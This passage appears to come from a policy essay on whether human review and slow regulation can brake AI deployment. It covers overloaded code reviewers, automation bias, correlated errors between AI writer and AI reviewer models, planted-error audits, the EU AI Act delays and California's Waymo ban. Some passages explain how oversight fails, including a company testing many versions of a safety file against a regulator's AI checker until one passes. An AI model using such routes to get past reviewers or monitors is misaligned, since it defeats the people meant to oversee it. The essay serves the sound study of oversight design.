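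The share of the firm's changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about hidden defects, because a team reverses a change only after noticing a problem, and a security hole might go unnoticed for years. Other companies should probably expect smaller gains, because this firm gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

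The evidence from AI developers' own code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Review was much rarer among "fleet operators", a group with heavier automation, at below 30% in the full sample. Their changes already received less review in early 2024, before agents for this kind of automation were in use. But the rate then was about 50%, so habit alone does not explain the difference.

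### How much AI research still needs people

The last human steps matter most in AI research, where removing them could speed up the technology itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI's performance there as uneven. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded in October on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13% in March. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

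These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose they delegated half their work and agents completed 46% of that half instantly. People would still have to do 77% of the total, so research could go at most 1.3 times as fast. The gain is larger if agents also do work that people would never have had time for, and smaller if people spend time checking failed attempts.

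Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If a project needed one training-run check and one complex inference task, and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided only about 20% of the time, and a person would have to step in otherwise.

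Choosing what to try has been another human step. Asked about ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI staff credited them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Human supervision of AI agents is already limited. The Rundown AI reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking them would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent work.

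Outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research despite these limits. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and research with vaguer goals may have gained less.

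### Limiting volume and catching errors

A human step can limit how much work gets through, and it can catch errors. It often does both, but it can do one without the other. A clerk who stamps 50 forms a day without reading them limits the volume but catches no errors. An inspector who opens one crate in a hundred may find a serious problem while barely slowing the shipment.

Academic conferences depend on people to write papers and to review them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

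The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three readings and the members did them all, each member would read about 50 papers, compared with 24 when there were 800 papers. They can ask outside experts for help, but most of those experts are probably busy writing papers or reviewing them for someone else.

The committee tried to protect both functions. It limited each author to five papers to keep the volume down. It also required a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which a visible human author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

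The video takes up the authors' time as well as the reviewers'. AI might write ten papers overnight, but somebody must still learn and present each one. This restores some of the effort of submitting a paper, and that effort rises with the number of papers, as it should for a brake. A clear talk shows that the author understands the argument, but the argument may still be wrong, so reviewers have to check the proofs. STOC lets them use AI for this, with the authors' consent, but holds them responsible for the result.

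STOC changed its rules before its own deadline, after submissions to two related conferences had risen by 50% and 66%. Its submissions still doubled, though nobody knows how many there would have been under the old rules. A limit of five papers probably affects only a few prolific authors, whereas much of the growth could come from newcomers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, therefore allows only one paper from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field, and up to 20 from everyone else. Even so, its submissions tripled to 60,000.

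Conferences have an advantage over most companies because their programmes have limited room and their reviewers routinely reject papers. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, management's target counted only accepted changes, so every rejection made the target harder to meet.

### How overload turns review into a signature

When work arrives faster than people can review it, either the queue grows, which limits how much work gets through but keeps the review intact, or reviewers give each item less attention, which clears the queue but weakens the review.

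Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day and one item in twenty contains an error. She is certain to find the error if she spends ten minutes on the item, and her chance falls in proportion if she spends less.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 96 | 5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 480 | 1 | 24 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

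She catches the same number of errors however much work arrives, and every additional error gets through with her signature on it.

Something similar happened at the firm that ordered its staff to double their output. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of the changes approved without comment may not have needed any. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, links the growing volume of AI-assisted code to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

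At first the firm's queue grew. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took 66 hours or more from start to finish. Waiting times then fell because, as He and colleagues show, the firm let more of the work bypass human reviewers, some of it through automatic approval, which stopped human review from limiting the volume. People had not learned to review faster, and the changes they commented on were still slower than before the growth began.

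More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to defer to automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events on the instruments, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time, although they knew the instruments were reliable and the aid could be wrong.

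Experts can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming her own is therefore a weaker check than she appears.

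Better AI makes errors rarer, and reviewers are more likely to miss rare errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Better AI can still make the process safer, since missing 30% of ten errors lets three through, while missing 7% of five hundred lets 35 through. But a reviewer's record from when errors were common overstates how much she now contributes to that safety.

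### What AI reviewers restore

AI can review code as quickly as AI writes it, which solves the problem of volume. Some companies have concluded that people should not be involved at all. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies insist that a person must remain accountable for every change.

Removing people from review is easier to defend if the alternative is a tired reviewer who spends one minute on each change. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read every line. Developers in the survey said AI review improved quality and speed. They also used it to understand changes and decide which ones deserved their attention, which could make better use of their time.

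An AI reviewer may overlook the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the work. Suppose AI writes 1,000 changes, of which 50 contain an error. A reviewer that catches 90% of errors of every kind leaves five. But if both models overlook the kinds of errors found in half of those 50 changes, the reviewer catches 90% of the other 25, and about 28 errors remain in total.

Different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. If they had chosen independently among three equally tempting wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Today's models are much better and may behave differently, but using a reviewer model from another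 company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent.

An independent check needs a different source of evidence, such as the results of running a program on real cases, rather than just a second opinion. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm each step of an argument without relying on an AI's judgement. On 6 October, OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results, many of them in a form that a proof checker can verify. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would catch such an error in any proof it was given, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. Most work, such as deciding whether to grant a loan, has no equivalent of a proof.

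People can provide some independent review by carefully examining a small random sample. The reviewer with 480 minutes could spend ten minutes on each of 48 changes. If 5% of all changes contained an error, she would have a 91% chance of finding at least one, no matter how many thousands of changes the AI had written. If only one in a thousand contained an error, her chance would be about 5%. Sampling therefore works well for finding common faults, but it would probably miss a rare one that could cause a disaster.

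### When a bottleneck is a brake

A human bottleneck slows adoption more when adoption is faster, but only as long as the organisation lets work wait for the person. It slows harmful systems more than harmless ones only if the person can say no and sometimes does. If reviewers approve everything, a dangerous system passes as easily as a harmless one, and the review adds only a salary and a fixed delay of a few seconds per item.

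A reviewer needs the authority to reject a change as well as the attention to spot its problems. She may see a problem and approve the change anyway because her manager can overrule her, or because she is more likely to be blamed for a delay than for a later failure. Refusing can also take unusual resolve when the danger is serious, as it did for the researchers who resigned from AI companies.

A working review step, such as an insurer's rule that a human adjuster must sign every claim decision, can act quickly and stop any item, but the organisation it restrains can usually drop it. The software firm let a third of its changes skip human review without needing a new law or outside consent. A legal requirement for human approval would make the step harder to remove, but it would not ensure that reviewers read what they sign.

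A decline in review quality is easy to miss because reviewers keep signing off. Several signs can reveal it, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign of failure | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent per item fall | Better tools, or simpler items | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find |
| The share of items rejected falls towards zero | The AI makes fewer mistakes | Have a second person recheck a sample of approved items |
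| The queue shrinks while volume grows | The organisation has hired more reviewers | Count the items that skipped human review |
| Managers overturn most rejections | The reviewers are too cautious | Follow up the overturned cases to see which caused problems |

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers are still checking the work. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. Suppose someone reviewing an AI's work used to spend 24 minutes on each item and reject 10%, and now spends two minutes and rejects 1%. If she still finds nine out of ten planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if she finds only two, she is no longer checking carefully.

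An organisation that tracks only the time spent on each review will encourage reviewers to leave files open while they do something else. Rejection quotas would be worse, because reviewers could meet them by refusing harmless work. Planted errors are harder to game, provided they resemble the mistakes the AI makes and reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

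## Assessing slow regulation

A company can usually drop its own review step, but not one that the law assigns to a regulator. Whether a slow regulator holds AI back depends on what the law allows while the regulator decides. Under an approval-first rule, nobody may sell or use a product until the regulator agrees, so delay keeps it off the market. Under permission by default, a product is legal until someone forbids it, so people can sell and use it during the delay.

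### Two rules with opposite effects

In September 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law, the application would take effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and each request restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. If Kelsey had merely been slow to respond, the drug would have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, however long that took.

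Most uses of AI need no approval.

| Use of AI | Rule in December 2026 | Effect of a slow regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans, in the US and EU | Approval first | Keeps it from patients |
| Driverless taxis in California | Approval first | Keeps them off the road |
| Driver assistance in new cars | Approval first in the EU; permission by default in the US, where carmakers certify their own cars | Holds it back in Europe and lets it through in America |
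| Hiring and credit-scoring tools in the EU | Permission by default until December 2027, then mostly checks by the maker before sale | Lets them through |
| Chatbots, coding agents and new frontier models | Permission by default, with some duties for large developers | Lets them through |

The same task can require approval in one setting and not in another. A hospital can't use scan-reading software until the FDA has cleared it, but a patient can already upload a scan to a general chatbot. Slow approval may therefore push people from a tested tool to an untested one.

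### What slow approval costs

People can die when an approval-first rule keeps good treatments from them. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, each extra year of review means 1,000 more deaths, but nobody can name the victims. An official who approves a dangerous drug may see its victims on television, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

A change in American law allowed economists to estimate the harm from slow drug approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs brought benefits of $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Some drugs from this period later proved unsafe and left the market.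 The researchers' extreme upper limit for the loss from those drugs was 56,000 years of life.

The life-years gained were converted from a sum of money rather than counted from patients, and they depend on assumptions about how drug companies set prices. Even so, the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss. The FDA became faster by hiring people, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. The result is therefore good evidence for giving regulators more staff, but much weaker evidence for abolishing approval.

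### Acting too early or too late

To avoid both mistakes, a regulator would need to know what a technology will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

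Collingridge thought control was possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily correct, so that mistakes would do little harm.

His dilemma would affect even a regulator that acted quickly. The American law professor Gary Marchant described another difficulty, the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that law falls behind technology because many laws are based on the assumption that technology will stay roughly as it is, and because legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adjust.

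Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic. Closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is, and may achieve little by the time the evidence is good. They conclude that the case for forceful action can weaken as information improves, and they want authorities to be able to act early and then revise their rules. However, an early rule may target a problem that turns out to be minor, and officials may find it hard to repeal.

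### The AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act is an ambitious attempt to end permission by default for some uses of AI. It classes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff updated in October 2026.

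| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two standards bodies for technical standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act, with high-risk rules due in August 2026 and August 2027 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply; the standards bodies miss a second deadline |
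| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI appears |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring, 16 months late |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, 12 months late |

The EU AI Act's first high-risk rules will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. By the earlier limit on tolerable delay, a brake that slow could contain only a problem that takes about four and a half years or more to double. ChatGPT did not exist at the time of the proposal, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

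The postponement shows that the effect of slow regulation depends on whether products can be sold before the rules apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties on high-risk AI, attributes the delay to late standards and to countries that were late in setting up their own authorities. High-risk AI was legal in the meantime, so the missing standards left it on the market without the new duties. If it had needed approval before sale, they would have kept it off the market.

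The extra time may have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027. Other companies will prepare early to avoid redesigning a product at the last moment, so the rules probably have some effect before they apply.

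Relaxing the rules was much quicker than making them. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the amending law, and legislators adopted it in less than eight months, about a fifth of the time they had needed for the original Act. However, an amendment is much simpler than a new law, and this one had a firm deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to take effect.

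The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the postponement even though she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time.

The same amendment banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law. Lawmakers can act fairly quickly when the harm is obvious, hardly anyone defends the product and a suitable bill is already under consideration.

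### California's six days

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

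The problem began before those six days. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, after which Waymo paused freeway rides for a while. In June it sent federal regulators a recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Counted from May, the delay was nearly six months, still quick enough for a problem that doubles every five months.

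The DMV was responding to a hazard, since nobody had been hurt in the construction zone. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the ban could cause some injuries if passengers take ordinary taxis on the same freeways instead. But a low average crash rate gives little reassurance to a road crew working in a closed lane. The order is also narrow. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the ban will end when the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

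The DMV could be this precise because it had changed its rules in April. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains. In August 2023, cars from Waymo's rival Cruise blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. Officials did not want to shut the company down, so they persuaded it to halve its fleet voluntarily. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

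The new rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs, where they go and in what weather. Officials took 20 months to go from a first draft to the final text. If they had started drafting only after the incidents of November 2026 and worked at the same pace, the DMV would have gained this power in July 2028.

### Why standing authority is faster

Standing authority is power that a regulator holds under existing law. A regulator that has it needs only to notice a problem, decide what to do and issue an order. If no regulator has it, legislators must first agree who should be responsible, draft a law, consult, win a vote and give companies time to prepare. Winning the vote alone took the EU more than three years.

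A licence strengthens standing authority because officials know which company to deal with and can demand data from it, and the company has something to lose. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. Waymo's cars stay off California's freeways until Waymo shows that they can handle construction zones, so the state does not have to show that they will hurt somebody there.

Officials can also act fast without a licensing system if an older law covers the harm. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy, made changes and brought it back within a month. The authority could act only because the chatbot had a privacy problem, and it would have had no such power over one that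 gave dangerous medical advice but complied with privacy law.

Automation can make an order easier to enforce. To keep thousands of human taxi drivers off the freeways, the police would have to stop each one. Waymo can change the routes of its whole fleet at once, and it extended its freeway pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. This applies to AI that one company runs centrally, but not to a model whose weights anyone can download.

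A regulator also has to find out what is going wrong. The DMV used to learn about stalled driverless cars from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report these stoppages, along with system failures and, during testing, hard braking. Police officers can send a company a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Even so, a video of the police incident spread widely before the DMV announced its order, and it is hard to know how much that publicity sped up the decision.

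### Faster filings and faster officials

Regulators get their power from the law, so automation does not weaken that power the way it weakens a strike. But automation can change how much paperwork regulators receive and how fast they can read it.

Suppose an agency can examine 100 products a year and AI helps companies submit 150. Under an approval-first rule, 100 products are waiting after two years, and a new applicant waits a year. Under permission by default, those 100 products are in use and nobody has examined them. If AI then lets officials examine 200 a year, they can clear the backlog under either rule.

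Evidence of the first effect is growing. Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and that the researcher Chris Schmitz attributes the rise to people using AI to file them. Many of these people probably had real grievances and had previously given up on the forms. Their complaints make the agency better informed if it can keep up, but the same staff would have a fifth of the time for each one. AI's role is less certain than the rise itself, because credit-repair firms were filing complaints in bulk before chatbots existed. Chen also cites a study by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon in which applications to a dozen research funders rose 57% from 2022.

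Interest groups also use AI to write to regulators. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles rejected proposed limits on gas heaters in June 2025 after receiving more than 20,000 objections through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI-assisted campaigning. The messages' effect on the vote is unknown.

The number of comments should matter less in American federal rulemaking. *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, by the former federal officials Marcum and Paine (2026), explains that agencies must by law consider what comments argue but need not consider how many they receive. A court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a significant argument, so 500 different and plausible objections, which AI can write in an afternoon, are more trouble for an agency than a million copies of one letter.

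The comment totals that journalists quote were unreliable anyway. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the count on Regulations.gov by claiming to represent up to 999,999 people, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one count from 310 to more than a million without using AI.

Officials have also been using AI. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a chatbot that helps its staff summarise reports of side effects, review trial plans and choose which factories to inspect. Within weeks, some employees told CNN that it had invented studies. In January 2026 *ProPublica* reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer expected a draft to take about 20 minutes.

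After publishing a draft of its new rules, the California DMV spent 20 months on a workshop, a hearing, two rounds of changes and public comment. Faster drafting would have saved very little of that time. AI could help officials sort the comments, but people outside the agency would still need time to read a proposal and object to it.

Faster officials don't always regulate more tightly, either. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI tool to find federal regulations to delete. The tool reviewed more than 1,000 regulatory sections at the housing department in under two weeks, the *Washington Post* reported. Officials could have used the same tool to look for gaps in the rules, so the effect of a faster agency depends on what its leaders want.

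Courts may undo some of the gains in speed. Former federal officials warn that judges could overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary from an association of environmental journalists. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that an agency must explain its decisions and that AI could make this harder. An official who adopted a model's summary without reading the evidence may be unable to defend the rule two years later.

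### When the same kind of system writes and reviews

If a company uses AI to write its safety file and the regulator uses a similar AI to check it, both systems may miss the same hazard. The company may also be able to test its file before submitting it. Suppose the regulator's AI wrongly passes 5% of bad files. A company with access to the same model could write 50 versions of a bad file, test each one and submit a version that passed. If the results were independent, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, so an error rate that seems tolerable for honest applicants would give almost no protection against a company willing to do this.

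The regulator can make this harder by keeping its system private and limiting how often a company may apply, but it would still learn less from paperwork than it used to. A careful 400-page safety file was once fairly good evidence that a company employed people who understood its product, because nobody else could have written it. An AI can now write the file for a company that has no such people. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper that offers arguments rather than data, Paz (2025) warns that even without AI, audits and certificates can create a false sense of control, because companies learn to satisfy the categories in a rule instead of reducing the harm.

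California requires evidence that is much harder to fake. A company has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that its cars are safe. Before it can run a commercial service with ordinary cars, it also has to test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). AI can write the safety case, but the company still has to drive the test miles. That distance is enough to reveal common faults but far too short to measure the rate of deaths.

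An agency would not solve the problem by refusing to use AI. Kolt and colleagues argue that manual oversight may be ineffective at the scale at which AI operates, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its flaws. An agency that read every file by hand would fall behind, and if products were permitted by default, those it hadn't reviewed would already be in use.

### Removing the brake by choice

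So far, politicians have weakened AI regulation more than automation has. The EU's standards were late because committees were slow, and legislators then voted for the postponement. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. In the United States, President Trump needed only his signature to revoke his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. The order had required some developers to report to the government.

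In May 2025 the House of Representatives also passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing them.

A bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would also have overridden some state laws. *Politico* published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Organisations that evaluate models would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent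 catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

California also relied on an "imminent hazard" when it restricted Waymo, but the DMV made that finding itself and acted at once. Under the Anthropic bill, officials would have had to persuade a judge first, probably using evidence that the developer held, and the model might have stayed in use throughout the case. Requiring a court's agreement protects companies from officials who act carelessly or for political reasons. A catastrophe is also far harder to demonstrate in advance than a car in a closed lane, which is a reason for court review but also makes a long hearing dangerous.

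The case for a single national rule is reasonable, since a small company may struggle to follow dozens of different state laws and much of that work protects nobody. But if Congress overrides state laws without giving a federal agency comparable powers, it removes regulators who could act within days and leaves the problem until Congress legislates again.

Governments also loosen rules because they fear that other countries will get ahead. Raposo reports that supporters of the EU's postponement spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, although the law's opening paragraphs put more weight on late standards. Companies do sometimes move. Pony.AI, a driverless-car developer that twice lost a Californian permit and later regained it, now operates in China, but it also had business reasons to be there, so the rules may not have driven it out.

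Relocating helps a company avoid a rule only if the rule covers something it can do elsewhere. Waymo cannot avoid California's rules on carrying passengers on the state's freeways by moving to Texas, and a firm that sells a hiring tool in France must follow EU law wherever its engineers work. A country has less control over how companies train models, because a developer can train one abroad and sell access wherever its use is still legal.

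## Setting the pace and replacing a failing brake

When an old brake weakens, people can still pace AI, which means deliberately choosing how fast to develop or deploy it. Pacing can be as broad as an international treaty or as narrow as one company's limit on its own software. Slowing AI also delays its benefits, so anyone who proposes pacing has to explain what the extra time would achieve.

### Whether society has a speed limit

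One argument for slowing AI development, from 2023, is that an economy can absorb new technology only at a certain rate. Prices, job contracts and university courses take years to adjust, so a faster pace adds risk without adding benefit. By a rough estimate, absorbing the first version of ChatGPT would take 5 to 10 years, so on this view society gained nothing extra when GPT-4 arrived a few months later. The proposal was to cap growth in the computing power used for the largest training run at 58% a year, which doubles it every 18 months. Under that cap, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in March 2029.

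But the claim that extra speed is useless is weak, partly because users can skip generations of a technology. Many countries went straight to mobile phones without laying a landline to every home, and a firm that first adopts AI in 2026 has no reason to start with a model from 2022. Waiting may even save the firm money, because it never has to fit its work around the weaker tool. Some benefits also arrive at once, since a programmer with a better coding agent can work faster that same week.

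A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI still needs years to train for another occupation, though, however good the next model is. The useful part of the argument is that society can absorb losses only so fast, even if it can enjoy gains immediately. Economists have modelled this limit for undiscovered harms and for workers who lose their jobs.

### Waiting while harms come to light

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when each sector of an economy should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. If the danger is real, it comes to light at some random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each quiet year makes the danger less likely. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

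yearly gain > μ × λ × η × K

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a real danger comes to light, η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology, and K is the total future loss if it is stuck.

In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. If K is 300 times the yearly gain, the expected loss starts at 1.5 times the gain, so the sector should wait. After ten quiet years, μ falls to about 13%. The expected loss is then just below the gain, so the sector should switch.

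K differs between sectors and changes over time, so the whole economy takes much longer. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path reaches every sector after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Full adoption should take longer when the technology improves faster because they assume that its harms grow with its abilities. By their formula, the safest sectors would adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones would adopt it much later.

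These numbers are not a timetable for AI. The formula works only if the technology improves more slowly than 4% a year, the assumed discount rate, so it does not apply to explosive growth. The case for waiting also depends on some sectors being unable to switch back. If every sector could, η would be zero and nobody would have a reason to wait.

For waiting to help, people must also learn something from it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence builds up at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, but many AI faults appear only in use. If nobody used AI in hospitals for ten years, doctors would learn little about how it fails there. Where learning depends on use, small trials are better than a ban. The journal version of the paper (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits the surprising result about faster growth to damages that are "large and proportional" to the technology's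 productivity.

In this model, unregulated firms would switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, and so adopt it before safer industries adopt AI. A single tax on all AI use would slow adoption but leave that order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt freely and the riskiest must wait until a set date.

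### Giving displaced workers time

There is a case for helping displaced workers adjust even if there are no undiscovered dangers. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies technologies that eventually make everyone better off but first cut some workers' incomes. It calibrates its model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as data entry. Workers left those jobs at about 2.7% a year. At that rate, only about a quarter would have left after ten years, which makes the estimate that society will adapt in 5 to 10 years look optimistic.

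The affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and did not recover until 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, shrinking to about 1% by 2020 in the least gradual case. This tax would have removed the workers' losses.

However, they found no overall gain from slowing technological progress, even without such a tax. A small tax discourages some automation, but the government can distribute the revenue. If researchers invent a technology later, everybody loses the output it would have produced in the meantime, and there is no revenue to distribute. The result supports taxing the use of AI to help people adjust, but is evidence against pausing research for that purpose alone.

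Lehr and Restrepo also describe work by Beraja and Zorzi, who favour temporary automation taxes for a different reason. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms automate too much, even leaving fairness aside, because they weigh present against future income at the wrong rate. For instance, a displaced worker who cannot borrow may need money this year far more urgently than the firm's shareholders do.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) connects the right pace of adoption to society's capacity to retrain people. In its model, AI eventually displaces the same number of workers whatever the speed, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. At the peak, the number displaced per year is the eventual total times the adoption speed, divided by four. If AI eventually displaces 20% of the workforce, the peak is 3% of the workforce a year at an adoption speed of 0.6 a year, and 6% at a speed of 1.2. Training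 programmes that could place 4% a year in new jobs would keep up with the slower path but fall behind on the faster one. Some people would then give up looking for work and, in the model, never return.

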